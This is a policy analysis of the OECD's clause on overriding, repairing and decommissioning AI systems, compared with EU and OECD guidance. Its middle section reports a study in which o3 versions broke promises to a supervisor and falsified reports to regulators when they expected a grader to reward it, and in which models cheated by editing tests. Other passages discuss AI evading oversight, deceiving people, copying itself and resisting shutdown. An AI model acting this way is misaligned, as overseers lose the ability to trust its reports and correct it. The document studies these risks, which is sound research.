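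Some researchers have answered by improving the model. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot is uncertain because it has to learn people's preferences from what they communicate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a direct shutdown instruction to what people communicate, so the robot does not have to infer the instruction from other behaviour. These changes make the game more realistic, but they keep the assumption Carey objects to, that the robot's objective is to satisfy human preferences.

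The off-switch game is still useful for interpreting the clause. It shows that a system can have good reasons to accept an override, and that those reasons depend on its confidence, its information and its assessment of the person in charge. The OECD's wording includes no such conditions, so people should be able to override a system that risks causing undue harm even if the system calculates that they are making a mistake.

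### Texts that are more explicit about loss of control

Governments have addressed resistance directly in other texts. On 22 May 2024, 19 days after the OECD revision, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement at the AI summit in Korea. They recognised that severe risks could come from the ability or propensity of advanced AI to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. "Propensity" refers to how a system tends to behave, which is close to the idea of corrigibility, whereas the override clause refers only to what people can do to the system.

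Like the OECD Recommendation, the Seoul statement is not binding, but it deals with "frontier" AI, and ministers planned further work on thresholds for severe risk. Most of the countries involved were also Adherents to the Recommendation. These countries had the terms to write a more specific clause within weeks of adopting the general one, which suggests that the OECD text is broad because it had to suit every AI system.

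The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to assess four risks, including loss of control. The code describes this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources. Developers agree to evaluate their models for these risks and decide beforehand how much risk they will accept. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

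The code therefore has both a capability threshold and a requirement that signatories look for resistance before it causes trouble, which the OECD's clause lacks on the product-safety reading. The threshold comes from the AI Act, which presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But the code does not define the requirements for effective human oversight, an omission that Manheim and Homewood criticise, so the developer still makes much of the judgement about how much supervision is enough. The European Commission can challenge that judgement, while nobody has that power under the OECD's clause.

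## Whether the clause addresses alignment

A system can be controllable, meaning that people can step in, without being aligned, meaning that it pursues what they intend. The override clause covers misalignment that appears in a system's behaviour or that someone has recognised as a risk of undue harm. It offers little protection against a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons. The OECD was familiar with the alignment problem by 2024. Experts at its 2022 workshop had called alignment unsolved, some governments had rated it a priority in the OECD questionnaire, and the OECD had published its own definition of misalignment two months before the Council adopted the clause.

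### Objectives that nobody wrote down

The 2019 Recommendation defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", which suggested that people always choose a system's objectives. On 8 November 2023 the Council replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". The override clause applies to AI systems as the Recommendation defines them, so it now plainly covers systems that pick up objectives during training. A developer cannot avoid the clause by pointing out that nobody programmed the unwanted goal.

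The OECD's *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (2024) explains the change and distinguishes four kinds of objective, which can overlap in a single system. The last three examples below are the OECD's own.

| Kind of objective | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and human-defined | The developer encodes it directly, often as a formula | A delivery planner that minimises total driving time |
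| Implicit in rules | People write rules for what to do, but not the purpose behind them | A driving system with a rule to stop at red lights, meant to prevent accidents and keep the car within the law |
| Implicit in training data | The system learns to imitate its data | A language model trained on human writing |
| Not fully known in advance | The system learns more about people's objectives by interacting with them | A recommender system that gradually works out what each user likes |

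Objectives in training data are the hardest to inspect. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, a blog post on the memorandum, the engineer may not know which objectives are implicit in the data. For example, a company might train a customer service model on conversations in which staff talked people out of cancelling their subscriptions. The model could learn to prevent cancellations even though everyone involved thought they were teaching it to be polite.

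The OECD maintains that a system's objectives can always be traced to a person who started its development, even when they are implicit. But it acknowledges that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. An AI agent looking for a cheap flight might adopt the sub-objective of getting past a website's block on automated visitors, then give that task to a second agent. The user started the search but never chose to bypass the block. Knowing who started it helps assign responsibility but does little to help predict what the agents will do.

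### A narrow definition of misalignment

In the memorandum, the OECD describes misalignment as a gap between a system's explicit objective and what its designers intended. The delivery planner would have this problem if its designers wanted fast and safe deliveries but included only driving time in the formula. It might then send vans past a school just as the children leave. An auditor could compare the formula with the designers' intentions, and the company could then correct the formula.

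The definition works less well when a system learns its objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. The explicit objective was to collect the coin, as the designers intended, so there was no misalignment by the OECD's definition, even though the agent had learned a different objective.

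AI researchers often call a badly specified objective "outer" misalignment and a wrongly learned one "inner" misalignment. The OECD's definition covers only the outer kind, although the most capable current models acquire much of their behaviour through training. It also leaves out users, so a chatbot designed to keep people talking for as long as possible would count as aligned even if most of its users wanted a quick answer.

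One practical reason for such a narrow definition is that an auditor can read a written objective but not one a model has learned in its weights. The memorandum was also meant to explain what counts as an AI system, not to set a safety standard. It accompanies the Recommendation but is not part of it, so Adherents have not committed to its definition of misalignment and can read the override clause more broadly.

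### Undesired behaviour as a sign of misalignment

The clause covers misalignment without using the word. People cannot read a trained model's objective directly, so they usually discover misalignment when the system does something they do not want. The clause applies to such undesired behaviour, and repairing the system could well mean changing what it pursues.

The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a post about its later work on AI risks, illustrates misalignment with a system that reviews job applications and learns from past hiring data to discriminate as the data did. Suppose an employer notices that such a system keeps rejecting qualified women. Recruiters can override its rejections while the developer retrains it to predict how well people do the job instead of whom the company used to hire. If that fails, the employer can stop using it.

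The employer does not have to know the cause before acting. The fault might lie in the data, the objective or an ordinary programming error, and finding out could take months. OpenAI similarly withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o before explaining that a new reward signal had probably contributed to the flattery. A clause that applied only to proven misalignment would be much harder to use.

This is a good argument that the clause covers visible misalignment, but not that it covers alignment in general, because a system's objective can be wrong long before its behaviour is. For example, one tutoring program might aim to teach children mathematics and another to raise their test scores. Both would explain fractions and set exercises, and a school might see no difference between them for years. If someone then uploaded a leaked exam, the second program would start drilling the children on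 the answers. The school could use the override clause only after the leak, although the program's objective had been wrong from the start.

### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a real version of this problem. Developers train many models by having an automated grader score their outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically.

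To tell them apart, the researchers changed the information about the grader that the models recalled and acted on. They did this by training the models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how any AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognised this as a test and gave the answer they thought would look good.

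Each comparison used two copies of a model. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one thing and the developers the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. A model that serves its developers should follow their stated preference in both cases, whereas a reward-seeking model should follow the grader's. The documents gave opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one stated preference, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

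The researchers first used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks it worked for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

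They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

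The most important test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The researchers measured how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
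| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early version's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The 9 percent is the most worrying number for anyone relying on the override clause, because an inspector who saw that copy of the late version keep its promise 91 percent of the time would have seen a mostly honest model. Its documents stated that OpenAI's leadership preferred finished tasks, so it was not being honest to please its developers. Its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, and the other copy shows the effect of changing that expectation. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because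 it was striking, the other copy recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, then made the promise and broke it.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On a harmless choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader. That tendency might survive a repair that only stopped them from editing tests.

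These results do not show how often released models behave this way. They come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training companies normally add before release. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. But the study is strong evidence that good behaviour can depend on the wrong objective, and that ordinary training can make this more common.

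### Finding misalignment early enough

The clause's wording on risk allows action before harm occurs, although critics could object that it works only after the fact. A developer could have sufficient grounds to act if it found before release that its model was honest only when it expected a reward for honesty, especially if the model was going to handle medical records or bank transfers.

The more serious weakness is that the developer has to look for such evidence, but the clause does not call for tests of a system's goals. Other parts of the Recommendation help somewhat. The AI system lifecycle includes a phase to "test, evaluate, verify and validate", and Principle 1.5(c) calls for risk management in every phase. But a company could satisfy both by checking that its model gives accurate answers and refuses dangerous requests. A reward-seeking model might do very well on those checks because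 they are a kind of grading.

Testing once is also not enough for systems that continue to learn. In *What is AI?*, the OECD points out that later adaptation can invalidate safety assurances made at deployment. Lasting assurance requires considering all the future versions that new data might produce, which is much harder than checking a system that never changes. The OECD suggests building automated tests into the process of adaptation, for instance to keep a system that was fair at first from becoming biased. Developers could do the same with tests for reward-seeking.

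Requiring tests of a system's objectives would have been difficult in 2024, and it still is. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their method extensively, and they warn that a reassuring result on a new model might only mean that the test had not worked. They are also unsure whether the method will remain usable, because more capable models might detect changes to their beliefs. A general principle for every AI system could hardly prescribe such an immature technique. But the Council could have asked developers of advanced systems to look for misalignment with the best methods available and report what they found.

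Even a clear result may not lead to a good repair. Højmark and colleagues suggest that retraining a reward-seeking model might only teach it what the grader rewards in one more situation. This is another reason to doubt repairs that developers judge by the same evidence they trained on. The clause can still deal with a known misalignment that has no trustworthy repair, because it allows people to restrict or withdraw the system.

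### Systems that serve bad aims faithfully

Alignment with designers or operators is not always desirable. Suppose a government uses facial recognition to identify everyone who attended a lawful protest. If the system makes no mistakes and does exactly what its designers intended, it is aligned by the OECD's definition, and that alignment makes it more effective against the protesters.

Part of the difficulty is that "alignment" can refer to several goals. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes aligning AI with people's instructions, intentions, revealed or ideal preferences, interests and values. The system in this example follows the government's instructions but works against the protesters' interests. A standard that required only alignment would have to specify whom and what the system should be aligned with.

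The override clause avoids this problem in one respect, because "undue harm" can include harm that a system's operators intended. The protesters could reasonably argue that the clause applies, but like the residents in the navigation example, they have no access to the off switch. Building the system to resist its operators would be dangerous, because it might also resist them when they were right. It is better to restrict operators through laws and courts.

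### Human-centred values in Principle 1.2

Principle 1.2 comes closest to such a restriction in the Recommendation. Under its first paragraph, AI actors should respect human rights, the rule of law, and "democratic and human-centred values" in every phase of a system's lifecycle. The paragraph's examples include equality, dignity, privacy, fairness and labour rights. In 2019 the phrase "human-centred values" appeared only in the principle's heading. In 2024 the Council removed it from the heading and added "human-centred" to the paragraph.

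Principle 1.2 directly addresses AI actors with bad aims. A government that uses AI to punish lawful protest violates it however well the system works. The principle does much less about misaligned systems, because it concerns the conduct of AI actors and not the objectives of their systems. An employer can, for example, sincerely respect equality, publish a good policy on discrimination and still use a system that has learned to favor men.

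The second paragraph of Principle 1.2 partly connects the two, because the safeguards it calls for should be consistent with the state of the art. Leading AI companies now routinely test their models for deception and other signs of misalignment, so these tests are arguably part of the state of the art for advanced models. On this reading, the standard that the principle sets for these companies rises every year, even if its wording doesn't change.

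But this is a generous interpretation. The only safeguard the paragraph names is human agency and oversight, which works from outside the system. A company could reasonably claim to meet the principle by filtering a misaligned model's outputs and having staff review the difficult cases. That might be enough for a system that sorts job applications, but it would be much riskier for an agent that can tell when it is being reviewed.

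The listed values can also conflict. For example, protecting privacy can make it harder to check whether a system treats different groups fairly, because the checker needs to know which group each person belongs to. The Council does not rank the values, which leaves room for different countries' laws, but Principle 1.2 therefore cannot be used to specify what an aligned system should pursue.

### The OECD's later work on future risks

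The OECD discussed misalignment much more directly in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published on 14 November 2024, six months after the revision. The paper drew on the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, chaired by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery (OECD, 2025). The experts had identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to notes on an earlier meeting (OECD, 2024), and the paper reduced each list to the ten most important.

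Misaligned objectives are among the ten priority risks. In *AI's potential futures*, its post about the paper, the OECD says it is difficult to specify objectives that fully match "human intent and values". It expects the resulting harm to become a greater concern as AI becomes more autonomous, and mentions "possible catastrophic consequences". It also describes all ten risks as present today, so it does not appear to consider misalignment merely hypothetical.

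"Human intent and values" is a much broader standard than the designers' intent in the memorandum. The legal publisher DataGuidance summarises the same risk as unexpected harm from misalignment with the preferences of "human stakeholders", which would include people who neither design nor use a system. By the end of 2024, the OECD had therefore moved towards a broader idea of alignment. It still described the problem mainly as one of specifying objectives correctly, a description that does not fit the coin-collecting agent either.

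Loss of control is not one of the ten priority risks, even though it was the reason the OECD had given its Council for the override clause. It could result from several of them, including misaligned objectives, unsafe competition between developers and accidents in critical systems. The chief executive of the research firm Emerj, who took part in the OECD's discussions that November, reported that some participants were concerned about losing control of advanced AI but most hesitated to make it a near-term priority. This is one participant's impression, but it is consistent with the published list.

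The paper's ten policy priorities include research on AI safety, and the OECD lists "alignment with human values" among the subjects governments should fund. Another priority is managing risk throughout a system's lifecycle, which includes assessing possible harms before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Funding research is a sensible response to an unsolved problem, but it gives a company no guidance on what to do with a model that may already be misaligned. The override clause could have supplied part of that guidance, but the OECD does not connect the clause to alignment in its post.

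The OECD's later references to alignment are mostly brief. Its page on AI risks and incidents presents its guidance for businesses as a way to keep their AI systems "aligned with broad societal values", a phrase that could describe almost any responsible use of AI. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is more specific, warning that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

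In an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, writing for themselves and not for the organisation, respond to similar incidents with agents. They note that behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict how a system will perform in use. They recommend reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the ability to adapt, because governments cannot reliably estimate many AI risks. These measures do not depend on knowing what an agent is pursuing, which is an advantage while tests for misalignment remain unreliable, but they do not correct the misalignment itself.

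## How the OECD has turned the clause into guidance and reporting

In January 2026 the OECD approved guidance for companies that covers overriding, repairing and decommissioning AI systems, although the guidance does not cite the clause. The OECD also collects voluntary reports from AI companies and has proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. Both could show how companies intervene when a system goes wrong, but the OECD does not use either to check whether companies are able to intervene. It has not yet reviewed how governments apply the clause and does not have to until May 2029.

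### An outdated web page

On 9 June 2026, more than two years after the revision, the OECD's AI policy website had a page on the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, with the current wording above a rationale for the old wording. The rationale still lists traceability and risk management as two ways of keeping AI systems robust, safe and secure, although the Council had moved both to Principle 1.5. It does not explain overriding, repairing or decommissioning, or cover information integrity.

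This is probably neglect rather than a sign of what the OECD thinks of the clause. But it could mislead a small company into thinking that good records and a risk assessment are enough to satisfy Principle 1.4.

One part of the old rationale is still helpful. The OECD points out that consumer protection and similar laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must work out how far those laws apply to AI. A government could treat "undue harm" the same way, for instance by using its existing product recall rules to decide when a company should withdraw a household robot.

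### Who the due diligence guidance is for

When the Council revised the Recommendation, it instructed the Digital Policy Committee to develop further practical guidance on implementing it. The main result is the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). It is a voluntary guide to both the AI Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which cover companies' conduct on subjects such as human rights, the environment and bribery.

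Due diligence, in this sense, is the process by which a company finds and deals with the harm it causes or might cause. It has six steps:

1. Make responsible conduct part of the company's policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track the results.
5. Tell people what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one.

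The OECD addresses three groups of companies. The first supplies data, computing power, hardware or money. The second designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems, and most of the practical examples are for this group. The third is made up of businesses of any kind that rely on AI in their own work. A company can belong to more than one group.

The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available, but under the EU's AI Act a deployer is usually an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that buys a system to rank emergency patients is therefore a deployer under the Act but a user in the OECD's guidance.

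### What companies should do when a system goes wrong

The relevant passages are spread over several steps.

| Remedy | What the OECD suggests | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Monitoring that includes "appeal and override"; ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate a failing system; temporary suspension | Developers, deployers and operators |
| Repair | Updates and further training after deployment; thorough testing before a suspended system returns | Developers, deployers and operators |
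| Decommission | Processes for phasing systems out safely | All companies |
| Decommission | Withdrawal if no fix is possible or robust enough | Developers, deployers and operators |
| Decommission | Ending a system's operation as part of the remedy for past harm | All companies |

The OECD's guidance takes its lines on deactivating failing systems and phasing systems out safely almost word for word from the two provisions of NIST's framework that most resemble the override clause. It does not mention the clause itself.

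The guidance never cites Principle 1.4(b). The OECD refers to the AI Principles as a whole and treats them as outcomes against which companies should assess their risks, so the clause applies indirectly. A table for each step lists related provisions in other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, Korea's AI law and NIST's framework. A company can use these tables to connect its shutdown procedure to American or Korean texts, but not to the OECD's clause. This hardly matters to an engineer deciding what to build, but it matters more to a government official who wants to know what the country has committed itself to.

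The guidance fills several of the clause's gaps, the first being when to stop. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, the OECD considers it important for a company to responsibly stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risks. This threshold is higher than the clause's "undesired behaviour" but easier to apply.

The OECD also explains how to judge severity, which helps clarify what "undue" means. A company should consider how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Biased advice that leads to cancelled welfare payments for thousands of families is severe because it affects so many people. Harm can also be severe when a chatbot encourages one person to self-harm, because the result may be irreversible.

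Preparation gets more attention than in the clause. Before deployment, a company could write a response plan that sets out:

- which events should trigger a response
- who is on the response team, including lawyers and outside experts
- which decisions each person can make, and which the company has automated
- how far the plan is binding

A plan like this would help ensure that someone on a hospital ward's night shift can reach the stop function, and would make it harder for managers to overrule a shutdown because of its cost.

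A company can also limit misuse without shutting a system down. It can exclude certain users, restrict how many outputs the system produces per hour, remove some of its abilities or prohibit some of its uses. For example, the maker of a voice-cloning program could block a fraudster's account without taking the program away from people who have lost their voice.

Finally, the OECD covers restarting a suspended system, which the clause does not mention. It says the company should test the fix extensively, ideally with outsiders, and that there should be "a high bar" for redeploying a model that has proved capable of causing harm. If the fix is not good enough, the company should consider decommissioning the model or working with governments and other companies on a wider response. The OECD acknowledges that recovery may be impossible in extreme cases.

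### Where the guidance falls short

The guidance is weakest for users. It recommends that all companies have contingency plans and a process for safe decommissioning, but its suggestions on overriding and deactivating systems are for those who build, deploy or operate them. The examples specifically for users at this step cover consulting workers and testing outputs. A hospital could follow the advice for users closely and still not give its nurses a way to override a bad ranking.

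The OECD says little about systems that might resist intervention. It does suggest that developers apply "state-of-the-art alignment and safety techniques", which goes further than the Principles. Its one example is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. As Carey showed for a related design, such a system can still ignore a shutdown instruction if its designers have made a mistake. The OECD does not suggest testing whether a system would interfere with its own stop function.

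Systems a company has already sold are another difficulty. The OECD suggests that a seller pressure a customer who misuses a system, for instance by restricting updates, technical support or access to servers. This would hardly work for downloaded models, and the OECD notes that enforcing licence terms may be difficult for fully downloadable systems.

All these suggestions are also optional. The OECD calls them practical examples and warns that not every one will suit every situation. It says due diligence should aim for improvement rather than perfection, and should be proportionate to a company's size and the severity of the harm. That is fair to a small firm with one low-risk product, but a small firm can also release a dangerous system, so severity should count for more than size when the two conflict.

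Companies face one form of outside pressure, which is a complaint to a National Contact Point. Governments that support the guidelines for multinational enterprises have these offices to promote the guidelines and handle complaints. Any person or organisation can bring a case, and the OECD hopes the offices will use the AI guidance when they consider one. The residents who suffer from a navigation app's detours could complain that a multinational company had ignored a harm it knew about. The office could offer mediation and publish recommendations, but the company could refuse to change the routes.

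### Criticism from OECD Watch

OECD Watch, an international network of civil society groups, campaigned for two years for a stronger text and was disappointed with the result. Its main complaint is that the OECD did not list, with detailed examples, the many harms AI can do to people, workers, the environment and competition. It also criticises the OECD for not singling out governments as users who may misuse AI in repressive states. It says the OECD should have been more explicit about the gaps in other AI standards, especially on consulting affected people and providing remedies.

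The complaint about harms is relevant to the override clause, because a company without a list of serious harms has more freedom to decide that nothing requires it to stop. The OECD says it omitted a list because a "risk-agnostic" text will stay useful as understanding of AI risks changes. This is a reasonable concern, but the OECD could have met it with a separate list updated every year.

The criticism about repressive governments is only partly fair, because the OECD advises companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest and to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. This gives the maker of a facial recognition system a reason to withdraw it even if the government using it is satisfied.

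OECD Watch still finds the guidance useful. It values the six steps, which cover points that many laws and standards miss. It also values the practical actions for each step and the emphasis on involving affected people throughout. It recommends that civil society groups cite the guidance in complaints and in advice to policymakers, and it welcomes the OECD's plan to publish online examples for particular risks and types of user. Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP) expected an online tool by mid-2026, according to its *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

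### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The OECD also runs a reporting framework that invites AI companies to describe their practices. It came out of the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. One of the code's 11 actions is to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations follow the code. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* describes a trial with 20 organisations from ten countries. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025, after the trial.

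CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists seven areas covered by the first questionnaire: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. None of these is specifically about stopping or withdrawing a system. A company could describe its shutdown procedures under risk or governance, but it could also report fully on its testing without making clear whether it can stop a model quickly.

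The first set of responses, from April 2025, came from 19 companies, according to the *Reporting Framework* of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, NTT and Salesforce. The group is small, but it includes several of the companies whose systems matter most for loss of control.

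The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses 20 of the submissions. In its summary, the OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Some also used AI tools to understand how their models behave. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reported that larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and gave information directly to clients in their contracts.

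These findings are mainly about discovering problems and do not show what happens once a problem is found. Participation was also voluntary, and companies with good practices have more reason to take part.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The organisation must attest to their accuracy and submit a new report every year. The OECD can remove it from the public list if it gave false information or did not act as it had described. However, someone would first have to discover the discrepancy, and removal from a web page is a mild penalty for a large company.

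Even an honest report describes a company's procedures, not how well they work. Anthropic took part in the first round, but a false tip its model gave the police the following year still went unnoticed for ten weeks. The reports would be more informative if the OECD asked companies how long they took to detect their last serious incident, how long they took to intervene, and when they last rehearsed a shutdown.

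On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework, with different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The new version also covers AI agents. Having different questions for each group makes the framework more useful for the override clause, which does not name a responsible party. If a model's developer and the company that deploys it both submit reports, readers can compare them to see whether each expects the other to handle shutdown.

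By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, ranging from Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI to the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The wider range will make the scheme more representative of organisations that use AI, but it could also make the average answer less informative about the most capable systems. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis.

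### A common format for incident reports

Reports of actual failures could provide better evidence. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) proposed a format that governments can use for voluntary or mandatory reporting, so that they can learn from one another's incidents. They began with 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the OECD's database of product recalls. They kept those that appeared in at least three sources and added others that provided essential details. The final format has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

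The format is for recording incidents and hazards, and Perset and colleagues state that they give no specific guidelines on preventive or corrective action. The OECD's due diligence guidance nevertheless cites their paper as the source for its advice on suspending and restarting systems.

Incident reports would be most useful for assessing the override clause if they recorded whether anyone tried to stop the system, how long the attempt took and whether it worked. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may want additional guidelines to obtain details of causes and mitigation from those with privileged access, such as the developer. Without such details, a government could count incidents but could not tell whether an override had failed or nobody had attempted one.

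The OECD planned to test the format by letting people submit incidents to its AI Incidents Monitor, a public database that drew its cases from established news media. Direct submissions would help because the news media can report an incident only once somebody has noticed it and made it public.

Serious incidents may also cross borders, as when companies in several countries use the same faulty model. But Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that governments have no operational criteria for deciding when an incident calls for international coordination. They propose shared triggers and thresholds that would leave each country free to choose its own response.

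### How the OECD monitors governments

The OECD has two main ways of tracking what governments do with the Recommendation. One is an online database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, which the OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents* page calls a "living repository". Countries and other contributors can add and update entries themselves. This makes it a convenient source of national strategies and laws, but governments have little reason to enter a policy that failed. A law in the database might require a stop function even if nobody knows whether companies have built one.

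The other is the Digital Policy Committee's report to the Council. The 2026 edition of the Recommendation lists no report after the 2024 one, so there is still no official assessment of how Adherents have implemented the current Principle 1.4.

Few governments answered the question about risks for the last report, so the next one will need better evidence. Under recommendation 2.5(d) of the Recommendation, governments should encourage internationally comparable indicators and gather evidence on how well they are implementing the principles. A simple indicator for the override clause would be the share of government agencies that have tested in the past year whether they can stop their most important AI systems.

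Five years is also a long time between reviews of a technology that changes this quickly. OpenAI released the original GPT-4o in the same month that the override clause was adopted, and the model's shutdown date came more than two and a half years before the next report is due.

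## How adhering governments took up the clause

The European Union and Korea both have laws requiring that people be able to intervene when certain AI systems go wrong. Neither law is documented as resulting from the override clause. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, about five months before the OECD adopted the clause. Korea enacted its AI Basic Act more than eight months after the clause was adopted, so the clause may have influenced it, but there is little evidence that it did. The influence of the OECD's definition of an AI system is much better documented, because the Council of Europe named it as the source of its own definition.

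### A test for uptake

Governments can do what the clause asks without having taken the idea from the OECD, so it helps to distinguish three grades of uptake:

- Documented uptake: a measure cites the Principles as revised in 2024 and repeats the override clause.
- Same function: a measure lets people override, repair or decommission AI systems, but it is older than the clause or has no documented link to it.
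- No provision: a measure on AI includes nothing of the kind.

The top grade requires both a citation of the OECD Principles and the content of the override clause, because a ministry could praise the Principles in a foreword and still leave public agencies without a way to switch off their AI systems. The cited version also matters, since the 2019 text had no override clause.

The grades measure how clearly a rule can be traced to the OECD, not how good the rule is. A leaflet that copied and cited the clause would get the top grade, while a law with heavy fines would get only the middle one if its drafters cited nothing. A measure may also cover only one of the three remedies.

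### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 20 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, together cover all three of the OECD's remedies. They apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of a sensitive use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or because of its role in a product under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that people can oversee. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

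Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it.

| OECD remedy | EU provision | Who acts | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Article 14(4)(d) | The person assigned to oversee the system | In any particular situation | That person sets aside or reverses the output, or does not use the system |
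| Override | Article 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee the system | No trigger specified | The system halts in a safe state |
| Repair | Article 20(1) | The provider | The provider has reason to think the system breaches the Act | The provider corrects it and informs distributors and, where applicable, deployers |
| Decommission | Article 20(1) | The provider | The provider has reason to think the system breaches the Act | The provider withdraws, disables or recalls it and informs distributors and, where applicable, deployers |

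The EU settled several points that the OECD left open. Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk system that ranks emergency patients. The developer must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital to put in place, or both. The nurse overseeing the system must be able to ignore a bad ranking and stop the system.

The nurse must also be able to monitor the system well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The override clause at most implies this condition. The developer has to help the nurse stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

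Article 20 also requires the provider to investigate the causes as soon as it becomes aware that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. If the hospital reported the problem, the provider must investigate together with the hospital. The provider must also tell the market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products are safe and lawful, what was wrong and how it responded. The OECD's clause includes no duty to investigate or to inform anyone.

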